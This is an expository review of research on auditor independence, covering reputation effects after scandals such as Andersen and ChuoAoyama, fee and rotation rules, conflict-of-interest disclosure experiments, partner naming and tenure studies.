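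Arruñada worries more about excessive liability. Auditors know things they could not prove in court, such as how far they trust a manager's plan to rescue a struggling company. If the law punishes every wrong call, they will ignore such knowledge and issue warnings to protect themselves, even where they think the company is sound. He argues that the market can partly correct rules that are too lax, because some auditors will build a reputation for balanced judgment, but not rules that are too strict. That correction works only if clients and investors can tell good judgment from leniency, which is hard when most audits end in the same clean opinion.

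### Knowing the client

Supporters of this view also expect long relationships to help auditors find problems. An auditor that has known a company for several years can check managers' explanations against how their earlier estimates turned out.

Arruñada and Paz-Ares (1997), in *Mandatory Rotation of Company Auditors*, argue that forcing companies to change auditors destroys this knowledge, which makes audits more expensive and auditors less competent. They also expect rotation to weaken the incentive to be independent, at least for auditors with many clients, because they would have less future profit to lose. The inequality above does not clearly support this second claim. A time limit that halved the future profit from every client would also halve the reward for pleasing any one of them, so damages would weigh more heavily against shading. The argument about knowledge is stronger, though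 an auditor that finds more problems may still choose not to report them.

### Whether clients leave after a scandal

If clients value an auditor's reputation, they should pay more for a reputable auditor. The early evidence that Simunic and Stein review is mixed. The eight largest firms charged no more than smaller firms in a sample of 397 American audits, but they did charge more in a sample of 136 Australian companies. Scandals test the value of reputation more directly. If reputation matters, clients should leave an auditor that turns out to be unreliable, and investors should pay less for the shares of clients that stay.

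Arthur Andersen is the best-known case. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, studied the three days after the firm admitted shredding a significant number of documents. Andersen's clients other than Enron lost about 2% of their market value, and clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). But Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, found that oil prices fell sharply at the same time and that Andersen's clients were in different industries from the other large firms' clients. Together these facts explain why Andersen's clients did worse than other firms' clients, and why its Houston clients did worst.

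Andersen's clients were also slow to leave. Skinner and Srinivasan cite research by Barton showing that 95% of departures came after prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, when clients had reason to fear that it would close. In *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou found that clients' share prices fell again around the indictment. Investors may have lost trust in the audits, but they may also have expected that clients would struggle to replace their auditor or that Andersen would run out of money to pay claims.

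Germany and Japan provide cleaner tests of reputation's effect, because investors there could recover little or nothing from auditors. In Germany, KPMG had audited ComROAD, a listed company later found to have committed fraud. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that KPMG's other clients lost about 3% of their value around the events of the scandal, and that more clients than usual left the firm that year. Most of the clients that left were small, recently listed companies like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have been dropping risky clients, which would produce the same pattern.

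The Japanese cosmetics company Kanebo overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Its auditor was ChuoAoyama, an affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and one of the country's largest audit firms. In 2005, prosecutors arrested former Kanebo executives, searched ChuoAoyama's offices and indicted three of its auditors. Even so, Skinner and Srinivasan count 469 listed companies as ChuoAoyama clients in that financial year, down from 471 the year before. In May 2006, the regulator ordered the firm to suspend its audit business for two months, and the number of clients fell to 362. Those that left include 52 that moved to Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC had set up to offer better audits. About 24% of ChuoAoyama's clients changed auditors that year, compared with around 1% at other large firms in most years.

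Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, as one would expect if they needed investors' trust more. The clients that left after the suspension did not follow their audit partners to new firms. But the suspension also made leaving easier, because Japanese law requires companies to have an auditor at all times and many clients had to look for a temporary replacement anyway. Clients' share prices fell only slightly over the whole affair. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) found that clients of other large audit firms also lost some value, so part of the damage from a bad audit may fall on the auditor's rivals.

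PwC's behaviour fits DeAngelo's theory better than the share prices do. When accounting irregularities emerged at another ChuoAoyama client, the broker Nikko Cordial, PwC announced that it would shut down what remained of the firm. PwC's chief executive said it had given up "a major amount of businesses" to protect its quality, though some press reports said the firm's local managers had made the decision.

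Other evidence is mixed. Skinner and Srinivasan cite a study by Lennox, which found that clients generally stayed with their auditors after audit failures in Britain from 1987 to 1994. In the United States, KPMG obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues found in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* that clients left KPMG at a higher rate after this became public in 2017. Reputation matters to some clients, but most of those at Andersen and ChuoAoyama stayed until the authorities acted.

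### What a critical report costs the auditor

An audit scandal embarrasses the client as well as the auditor. Companies that avoid the auditor afterwards may want a more careful one, or they may want one that will not make them look bad. Opinions on internal controls help separate these motives. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors of larger listed American companies have had to report on the companies' procedures for preventing and catching errors in their accounts. An adverse opinion means the auditor found a weakness that could let a material error through. It reflects badly on the client but suggests the auditor did its job.

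Cowle and Rowe (2022) found in *Don't Make Me Look Bad* that audit offices that issue more adverse opinions grow more slowly. They measured growth among clients that had not received such an opinion, so the result does not simply reflect companies firing an auditor that had criticised them. The effect was stronger when the company that received the opinion was more prominent.

In a 2019 draft of the study, Cowle and Rowe used 4,996 yearly observations of American audit offices from 2004 to 2016. Each adverse opinion an office issued was associated with 2.2 percentage points less client growth and 6.1 points less fee growth over the following year. The average office had about 13 clients, so this meant roughly 0.3 fewer clients than otherwise expected. Its fees normally grew by 5.4% a year, so the drop associated with a single adverse opinion was enough to cancel a year's growth. The effect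 shrank in the second year and disappeared in the third.

Clients that left these offices tended to move to ones that issued fewer adverse opinions. The offices they left then had a smaller share of clients that misstated their accounts, which suggests that the companies most in need of scrutiny were avoiding it. Offices that had just found serious weaknesses may also have turned away risky clients, which would explain part of this pattern. But the published study found that offices recovered some of their lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions.

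Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) describes Eric Lohwasser's finding that companies whose profits fell just short of analysts' forecasts were more likely to dismiss their auditors. The dismissals were apparently punishment for not letting managers close the gap.

These results may well be compatible with Erinc and Pettinicchio's finding that companies prefer auditors with good inspection records. A good record reassures investors without harming the client, while an adverse opinion embarrasses the client, so companies would be most attracted to an auditor that has a good record and rarely criticizes its clients.

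Cowle and Rowe's results point to a cost of honest reporting that the inequality leaves out. If an adverse opinion also drives away 0.3 of a client on average, reporting costs the 100-client firm in the example about $800,000 instead of $500,000. Honest reporting is still more profitable, but only if the chance of exposure is above about 3%. The local office bears this loss itself, whereas a scandal would hurt the whole firm.

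### Where the incentive fails

A shaded judgment may well have less than a 3% chance of being discovered. When an estimate turns out to be wrong, outsiders can rarely show that the auditor doubted it at the time, and if the company recovers, nobody has a reason to look. Exposure may also come only after the partner responsible has retired. Arruñada therefore wants regulators to concentrate on giving the market better information about auditors, so that clients can punish bad work themselves. The threat of exposure may also do little to correct the unconscious bias that Bazerman, Moore and colleagues describe, though it does give firms a reason to have auditors check each other's judgments.

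For reputation to discipline auditors, clients must also be able to switch to another firm. When the Japanese regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, it admitted that it was not sure every client could find a temporary auditor. It had timed the suspension to begin after the annual reporting season, and the accountants' professional body discouraged other firms from poaching clients. Murase, Numata and Takeda, in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, found that sensitivity to reputation declined after ChuoAoyama's successor collapsed, which left companies with fewer large auditors to choose from. A shortage of auditors does help independence in one way, because a client cannot easily replace an auditor that criticises it.

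Reputation gives auditors the least incentive to be honest when buyers want only a certificate. A company may need an audit to satisfy a law or a contract, and perhaps nobody will ask how good it was. If a scandal drove away one in twenty of the large firm's other clients instead of one in four, the firm's expected loss from shading its findings would fall to about $250,000, half of what it would lose by reporting honestly. Reputation protects outsiders only if enough of the auditor's clients have lenders, investors or customers who would trust them less for using a bad auditor.

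## The view that rules can contain the threats

Standard-setters and regulators agree that a client who pays its auditor threatens the auditor's independence, and they do not trust reputation alone to counter the threat. They still let the client pay, but they identify how a client might sway an auditor, for example through shares in the client, consulting work, long acquaintance or the prospect of a job, and write a rule against each.

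IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) apply this reasoning to fees. Before accepting the work, the audit firm must decide whether the threats its fee creates are at an "acceptable level". It considers how much the client matters to the firm, how the firm pays its partners, who agrees the fee for the client, and whether an oversight body reviews the firm's audits. If the threats are too great, the firm must either reduce them, for example by having an uninvolved accountant review the work, or turn the client down.

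The weakness of this procedure is that the firm assesses its own impartiality. Fixed limits matter because they apply regardless of that assessment.

### The main limits

The table lists the main limits for auditors of listed companies. The limits in the international code and the EU rules also cover auditors of some other organisations of public importance, such as banks and insurers.

| Threat | What the rule restricts | International code | United States | European Union |
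| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | Years a lead partner may serve | 7, then 5 away | 5, then 5 away | 7, then 3 away |
| Familiarity | Years an audit firm may serve | No limit | No limit | 10; countries may allow 20 after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Familiarity | Lead partner taking a senior job at the client | Wait of about a year | Wait of a year | Wait of 2 years |
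| Self-interest | One client's share of the firm's fees | Over 15%: consider outside review after 2 years, normally leave after 5 | No fixed limit | Over 15% for 3 years: report to the audit committee, which can allow at most 2 more |
| Self-interest, self-review | Non-audit services | Ban on work the firm might later have to audit | List of banned services | List of banned services; other services capped at 70% of audit fees |
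| Self-interest | Auditors' shares in the client | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Several of the American rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 201 bans auditors from selling the companies they audit services such as bookkeeping, valuing assets and designing financial systems, because they would then be checking their own firm's work. Section 203 requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to rotate. Under section 206, a firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The Act also made audit committees rather than managers responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

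Most of the European limits come from Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in 2016, but the two-year wait and the ban on shares come from the EU's Audit Directive. The Regulation caps a year's non-audit fees at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years, so a client that has paid €1 million a year for its audit can buy up to €700,000 of permitted consulting. Countries can set stricter limits, and Quick and colleagues report that Spain makes lead partners rotate after five years and excludes an auditor that gets more than 30% of its revenue from one client.

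The international limit on dependence, 15%, is generous compared with the incentives it is meant to control. In the earlier example of the large and small audit firms, if the firm pays no damages, shading a report becomes profitable once a client supplies about 2.4% of the firm's future profit. At 15%, the chance of discovery would have to be about 35%, rather than the 5% assumed in the example, for honest reporting to be more profitable. The firm can also stay above 15% for five years before it has to stop auditing the client, and longer if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest.

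The code sets no numerical threshold for how much a single partner or office depends on one client's fees. A client might provide 1% of a large firm's fees but most of one partner's work. In such cases, IESBA suggests having someone who did not work on the audit review it, or making sure that the client's fees do not significantly affect the partner's pay. The code bans audit fees that depend on the result, without exception.

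These fee rules remain current. The English accountancy body ICAEW based its latest code on the international code of October 2025 and added its own requirements. The code has applied since 1 July (ICAEW, 2026).

### Inspectors and penalties

Public inspection checks the audit work itself, which limits on auditors' ties to clients cannot do. It makes a slanted report more likely to be discovered, and fines make discovery more expensive for the auditor.

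Spain's regulator inspects auditors of listed companies and other important organisations at least every three years. A firm that breaches the independence rules intentionally or through gross negligence can be removed from the register or fined 3% to 6% of its audit fees for the previous year. If the chance of discovery is 5%, even the top fine costs the firm an expected 0.3% of a year's fees, whereas losing one of 100 equal clients would cost it 1% of its fees every year. The other penalties may well deter more, because the regulator can suspend the partner for up to five years and a firm it has punished cannot audit the same client for the next three.

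Quick and colleagues asked Spanish auditors and small investors to rate 50 measures that might strengthen independence. Investors put oversight, controls and sanctions near the top. Auditors also favoured oversight, but ranked most sanctions lower. The survey covers only what people find reassuring, which is independence in appearance, so it cannot show which measures change audits.

In the United States, the PCAOB is changing how it inspects audit firms. Its standard on how firms manage the quality of their own work, QC 1000, was due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). But the board has proposed dropping some of its 2024 requirements, including one that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, expects the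 board to redesign its inspections around firms' quality-control systems, and acknowledged that this might be tougher on firms (Center for Audit Quality, 2026, *Conversation with SEC Leaders*).

Inspecting the system could expose incentives that affect many audits at once, such as promoting partners for keeping clients, but it is less likely to expose one lenient judgment about one company. Rules that rely on inspectors also become less dependable when political support for inspections weakens. Cohn (2026) reported in August, in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the board to strengthen inspections and enforcement, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

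### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is the least restrictive rule because it bans nothing. Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah's *The Limits of Transparency*. In auditing, ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients* lists mandatory fee disclosure among the changes to the international code. Disclosure is meant to make readers who learn of a conflict trust the auditor's opinion less, and to make auditors behave better because they are being watched.

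Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can do the opposite. They had 147 students estimate the value of six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for more accurate estimates. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value to each estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose adviser gained from high guesses read a disclosure of this in large type, directly under the advice.

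The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
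| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 above their private estimates to $7.10. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their errors grew.

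The harm to estimators is less clear than the change in the advice. With disclosure, their guesses were almost exactly right on average, but they did worse because the guesses were more scattered. People generally undervalued the jars, so discounting inflated advice could take them further from the truth.

Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the first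 experiment.

Later work qualifies this result. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), whether disclosure backfires depends partly on how recipients of the advice respond. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the perverse effects in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying.

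Auditors have less room to exaggerate than these advisers did, because most audits end in the same standard opinion. They also face inspectors and lawsuits. But the estimators could at least subtract a few dollars from the figure they were given. An investor who learns that the auditor earned large consulting fees has a harder task, because a clean opinion contains no number to adjust. Fee disclosure is probably more useful to an audit committee, which can change the auditor or stop buying the consulting.

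Disclosing more about the audit itself may do more good. *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* links new British reporting requirements for auditors and audit committees to significantly better audits, and finds no significant extra cost.

### Putting a partner's name to the audit

Another light rule requires the lead partner to sign the audit report in their own name. Britain has applied it to financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' audits just before and after the change, using companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe as a comparison in part of the analysis. After the change, unexplained accruals fell and auditors qualified their opinions more often, which suggests that they were more willing to object. Audit fees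 also rose.

The first signed reports came out during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and the foreign comparisons can only partly correct for that. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues detected no substantial change in audit quality after a similar rule in the Netherlands (*Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*).

The PCAOB also began, in 2009, by considering whether to require partners to sign audit reports. Audit firms objected that partners already felt accountable and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits. The board then proposed printing the partner's name in the audit report, and finally settled for naming the partner in a separate form on its website, which firms can file up to 35 days after the report appears. The firms were much less worried about legal liability under this version, but investor groups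 thought it would also do less to make partners feel responsible.

The naming of audit partners began with reports issued on or after 31 January 2017. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year. But a simple year-to-year comparison can't separate the effect of naming partners from the effects of anything else that changed.

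Cunningham, Li (who also co-wrote the British study) and colleagues found similar improvements at first in *What's in a Name?* (2019), then checked whether the rule explained them. They used two comparison groups: companies that had already named their partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule began. If naming improved audits, audits by newly named partners should have improved more than those in either group. Eight of nine quality measures showed no significant difference. The exception was that companies with newly named partners recognised bad news in their profits sooner relative to good news. Fees at these companies rose about 4% more than in the first comparison group, but not significantly more than in the second.

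This is better evidence than the before-and-after studies, and it makes a large immediate benefit unlikely. A modest benefit is still possible, since the plausible effects on the eight measures ran up to a third of a standard deviation. Restatements, the measure with the best record, usually take two or three years to emerge, so Cunningham and colleagues used predicted misstatements instead. The study also tested a rule that required only a name on a form, which is weaker than the British signature requirement, though the Dutch result gives little reason to expect much benefit from signatures either.

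### The tie that remains

Critics reply that all these rules deal with ties an outsider can see and leave the payment in place. Don Moore, who helped run the disclosure experiments, says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that "the real problems are the conflicts themselves" and that policy should look more at eliminating them. An auditor with no shares in the client, no consulting contract and a new lead partner still knows who hired the firm. If working for one side is enough to bias people, as his experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents suggest, a 15% limit on fees will not remove the bias.

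Scandals have continued under the rules. Quick and colleagues point to Wirecard in Germany and Carillion in Britain, which both collapsed after the European reforms took effect. These cases show that the rules can fail, but they do not show how many failures the rules have prevented.

IESBA replies that users of accounts generally accept auditors being paid by their clients, and that other people can limit the harm. Directors rather than managers can agree the fee, a regulator can set it, and inspectors can review the audit. These safeguards are a reasonable answer to deliberate leniency, which someone else can catch. They work less well against sincere bias, because a reviewer may find the auditor's reading of an unclear rule defensible, and directors still represent the company.

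Regulators also have to weigh the drawbacks of stricter rules. In June 2026, SEC Chief Accountant Hohl described a company whose chairman said independence restrictions had left it with no choice of auditor (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). Large multinationals can use only the biggest audit firms, and a firm cannot audit them if it sells them services that auditors are barred from providing. Hohl is reviewing the American rules and denies that he means to weaken them. The SEC will not propose changes to its own rules before 2027.

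One reason for the review is that private equity funds are buying into accounting firms. A fund could own part of an audit firm and a stake in a company the firm audits. That would create a new financial tie even if every auditor obeyed the ban on holding shares.

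## Does a long relationship make auditors lenient?

Rotation rules are based on the idea that auditors become less reliable the longer they work with a client. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) quotes the European Commission's case for limiting how long a firm can audit the same client. The Commission thought that long relationships weaken an auditor's scepticism and let old mistakes carry over from year to year. It also thought replacing the partner in charge was not enough, because the new partner would still feel pressure to keep the firm's client.

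An audit firm may keep a client for thirty years while changing the lead partner every five. Changing the partner should help if partners go easy on managers they have come to trust, but if the firm is lenient because it wants to keep the client, only changing the firm will help. It also matters whether the company chose to change auditors or was required to, because a company that dismisses its auditor usually has a reason, and that reason may also affect its accounts.

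### Companies that keep the same audit firm

Early American studies found little sign that audits get worse as an auditor stays with a client longer. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched on industry and size. Companies whose auditor had served for two or three years had lower-quality accounts than those whose auditor had served for four to eight, and there was no decline at nine years or more. *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* (Myers, Myers and Omer, 2003) looked at unexplained accruals and generally found higher-quality earnings where the auditor had served longer, after allowing for the company's age, size, growth and cash flow.

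Other researchers have linked short tenure to more restatements, more fraudulent accounts and fewer going-concern opinions just before a bankruptcy, according to Singer and Zhang's review. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) measured audit quality more directly, using one international audit firm's internal reviews of 265 American audits, according to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). The reviewers counted deficiencies across 55 parts of the work. They rated audits of SEC-registered companies lower in the first year than in later ones.

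A new auditor does not yet know the business, which would explain a weak first year. Very long relationships appear safe, but this is harder to interpret because most of these studies compare companies that have kept their auditor with companies that have not.

### How selection can hide leniency

When risky clients leave early, long relationships can look beneficial even if they have no effect, and real harm can be hidden. Suppose 100 companies hire new auditors, and 40 of the companies are risky. Over the next ten years, most of the risky ones fall out with their auditors and leave. The auditors that remain grow lenient, so errors become 50% more common at every kind of company.

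| | First year | Ten years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky companies | 40, of which 10% have an uncorrected error | 5, of which 15% have one |
| Steady companies | 60, of which 2% have one | 55, of which 3% have one |
| Expected number with an error | 5.2 out of 100 | 2.4 out of 60 |
| Overall error rate | 5.2% | 4.0% |

The error rate among the 60 companies that stayed has risen by half since the first year, when 1.6 of them, or 2.7%, would have had an error. A researcher who compares new audits with old ones would miss this rise and wrongly conclude that long relationships are harmless or even helpful.

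Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, followed pairs of companies and auditors. Pairs that went on to have long relationships differed at the outset from pairs that soon split up, in ways that also predict audit quality. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that quality changed over the course of a relationship. This removes much of the support for the idea that long service improves audits, but it does not show that long service harms them.

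It also doesn't prove that nothing changes, because gains from learning could cancel losses from leniency. Within one relationship, tenure increases with the calendar year, so a slow decline is hard to tell apart from a general change in accounting or enforcement.

Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, find that longer tenure makes audits better and cheaper to produce, and makes clients less likely to misstate their accounts. They estimated a model in which companies and audit firms look ahead when they choose each other. The model accounts for selection by describing these choices, so the result depends on how accurate that description is.

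### How long misstatements last

Singer and Zhang started instead with companies that had misstated their accounts, and measured how long each misstatement lasted by counting the annual reports it affected. An error that appeared in a quarterly report but was gone by the annual one counted as zero. They measured the auditor's tenure only up to the start of the misstatement, so that the misstatement's length could not influence the tenure figure.

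Singer and Zhang's main sample has 3,465 American misstatements from 2000 to 2013. A misstatement affected 0.92 annual reports on average when the auditor had served for three years or less, and 1.49 when it had served for eleven years or more. Part of this gap arose because companies with long-serving auditors were larger, and errors at large companies take longer to find. After adjusting for such differences, Singer and Zhang estimate that misstatements were about 9% shorter under new auditors, and 6% longer under long-serving ones, than under auditors in between.

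These effects are modest and do not necessarily mean that long-serving auditors did worse work. The sample contains only errors that somebody eventually found, and Singer and Zhang do not know whether the auditor, the company or the SEC found them. An auditor that knows its client well may also catch the simple errors before publication, leaving only the hard ones, which last longer.

Arthur Andersen's collapse provides a better test, because its clients were forced to change auditors in 2002. Singer and Zhang found 87 former Andersen clients with a misstatement that began in 2000 or 2001 and was still uncorrected when the new auditor arrived. They matched these with 868 misstatements at companies of similar size that kept another large auditor throughout. The misstatements lasted an average of 2.98 years at the former Andersen clients and 3.43 years at the others, a difference of about five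 and a half months.

Some Andersen clients followed their old audit team to another firm. Singer and Zhang scored each client from zero to five on features that made this likely. The benefit of changing firms shrank as the score rose, and on their estimates it disappeared at a score of about four. This suggests that the benefit came from new people rather than from a new firm.

The new auditors may instead have looked harder because they distrusted anything Andersen had approved. If so, the effect should have been strongest at clients of the offices behind its scandals, such as Houston. Singer and Zhang found no significant difference, but only about 16% of the 87 clients (around 14 companies) came from those offices, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

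Despite this doubt, the Andersen comparison is the best evidence that a new audit firm can expose errors its predecessor missed or tolerated. It does not cover the new errors that an auditor might miss because it is unfamiliar with the client.

### The partner in charge

Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, studied Australian companies when partner rotation was not mandatory. Partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion when the company was in distress. Carey and Simnett also found some evidence that these partners' clients more often just reached a profit target and less often just missed one. They found no link between partner tenure and unexplained accruals.

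The going-concern result looks more like leniency than ignorance, because the distress was visible in the accounts. But the partners were not assigned at random, and they may have stayed with companies whose troubles they had good reason to think were temporary.

The largest American study found almost no effect. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data include 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them because the partner had reached the five-year limit. Accruals, going-concern opinions and inspection findings were unrelated to how long the partner had served. The study was large enough to detect a change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets per year, or $700,000 at a company with $1 billion in assets.

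The only measure that changed was the frequency of restatement announcements, which rose in the two years after a new partner took over. This is consistent with new partners finding old errors. Still, Gipper and colleagues conclude that there is little support for an average benefit from a new partner's fresh perspective, and they kept that conclusion in the published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*.

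These data don't show how a partner behaves after ten or fifteen years with one client, because American law does not allow it. Gipper and colleagues think the five-year limit may be short enough to prevent a decline, or that lawsuits and inspections may keep American partners careful anyway.

Audit firms also work to prevent harm from a change of partner. In a new partner's first year, the team spends more hours on the audit and the client pays less. Over the following years the hours fall and the fee rises. At large and complex clients, partners' hours go up in the last year before a change, apparently because the successor is already following the outgoing partner's work, which accountants call "shadowing".

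Gipper and colleagues also found direct evidence of selection. Some partners left before their five years were up without an evident reason such as retirement or promotion, and restatements and inspection findings were more common than usual in the year before they left. Audit firms apparently remove some partners whose work is poor, so those who serve a full term may be better than average to begin with.

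*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, another American study, found that clients' accounts were worse in a new partner's first two years than in the predecessor's last two. Its dates for partner changes were inferred, because little public information identified the partners. Gipper and colleagues used the regulator's records and compared each client with itself over time, so their result deserves more weight.

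The clearest sign that changing partners can improve audits comes from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used records of auditors' adjustments to draft accounts. They found that adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year before a compulsory change and in the new partner's first year after it. A rule set the timing of the change, so the partners did not choose it. More adjustments could also mean that clients had prepared worse drafts, but clients had no obvious reason to do so just as a partner's term was ending.

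The benefit of changing partners may depend on how weak the other checks are. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) found that audits at 273 Chinese listed companies improved for three years after a compulsory change of partner, but only in provinces where the legal system was less developed and no small group of audit firms dominated the market. This could explain much of the difference between China and the United States.

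An auditor's relationship with a client can survive a compulsory break. Chinese partners can return to a client after a cooling-off period, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* finds that those who did gave the client more favourable audit opinions. The old partner was also more likely to return if the client had faced large adjustments shortly before the cooling-off period ended. Companies that disliked the replacement's adjustments may have asked for the old partner back.

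### Forcing companies to change firms

Few countries required companies to change audit firms before the European Union did, and the evidence from those countries conflicts. Spain had such a rule in the early 1990s but abandoned it before any company had to switch, so it is unsurprising that one study found going-concern opinions as common under the rule as after it.

Italy has required audit firm rotation since 1975. During the period covered by the studies that Singer and Zhang review, a firm could serve for at most nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found higher unexplained accruals in the first three years after a compulsory change than later in the relationship. Livne and Pettinicchio (2012) found no change in earnings management in the year after the switch. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that auditors became more cautious about the profits they would accept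 in the last three years before they had to leave.

Harris and Whisenant (2016) found less earnings management and earlier recognition of losses in South Korea and Brazil after rotation became compulsory. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) looked at South Korea alone and found no significant improvement in accruals. A law removes the problem of companies choosing when to switch, but comparing the years before and after it can mislead, because governments tend to reform auditing after scandals, when managers and auditors have other reasons to be careful.

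The European rule is still recent for a test of this kind. It took effect in June 2016, so a company that hired an auditor that month reached the ten-year limit only this year. In countries that allow an extension after a public tender, that company can keep the same firm until 2036.

A 2003 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by Singer and Zhang, found that changing firms could add as much as 20% to the cost of the first year's audit. A company that pays $1 million a year and changes firms every ten years would pay up to $200,000 extra per change, or 2% of its audit costs over the decade. This excludes the time its staff spend explaining the business to the new auditors.

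The new auditor may bear much of this cost at first. Gipper and colleagues examined 431 changes of audit firm. The new firms charged much less and worked many more hours in the first year, then made up most of the difference over the next five years. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find a deficiency in the first-year audit, though the new auditors were also more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's controls. Most of these companies presumably changed firms by choice, and some may have done so because they were in trouble.

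American investors seem to have expected compulsory auditor rotation to do more harm than good. Reid and Carcello (2017) identified ten events between 2011 and 2013 that made an American rotation rule more or less likely. Share prices reacted negatively when the rule became more likely and positively when it became less likely. Cheynel and Zhou also argue against such a rule because, in their model, it forces companies to give up the benefits of long auditor tenure.

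Even if mandatory auditor rotation works, ten years may be the wrong limit. Singer and Zhang found that each extra year of tenure made misstatements last about 2% longer during the first ten years, with no significant effect after that. They conclude that a US limit would have to be shorter than ten years to work. But a shorter limit would also mean more first-year audits, which are often the weakest.

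### Inspectors who come back

Teams carry out financial audits, and outsiders seldom know who did the checking. Individual auditors are easier to study in factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009. The records came from a company that checks whether suppliers to international brands obey rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety.

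Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories fix problems over time. The auditing company told them that it assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. If so, whether an auditor returned was unrelated to the factory's condition, and it is fairly safe to conclude that having a returning auditor lowered the count.

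The effect is small, half the size of the 8% difference between audits that the factory or its agent paid for and audits that the buyer paid for. Although knowing a particular factory made auditors find or report fewer violations, general experience had the opposite effect. Auditors with more years at the company reported more violations, with the gain levelling off at roughly nine years.

Some of the missing violations may have been trivial ones that a new auditor would list and a returning auditor would sensibly ignore. A count of violations can't show whether this happened. Inspections in general have a similar problem, according to George Ball of Indiana University. He prefers to look at product recalls because fewer violations may just mean that a plant has improved, Today's Medical Developments reports.

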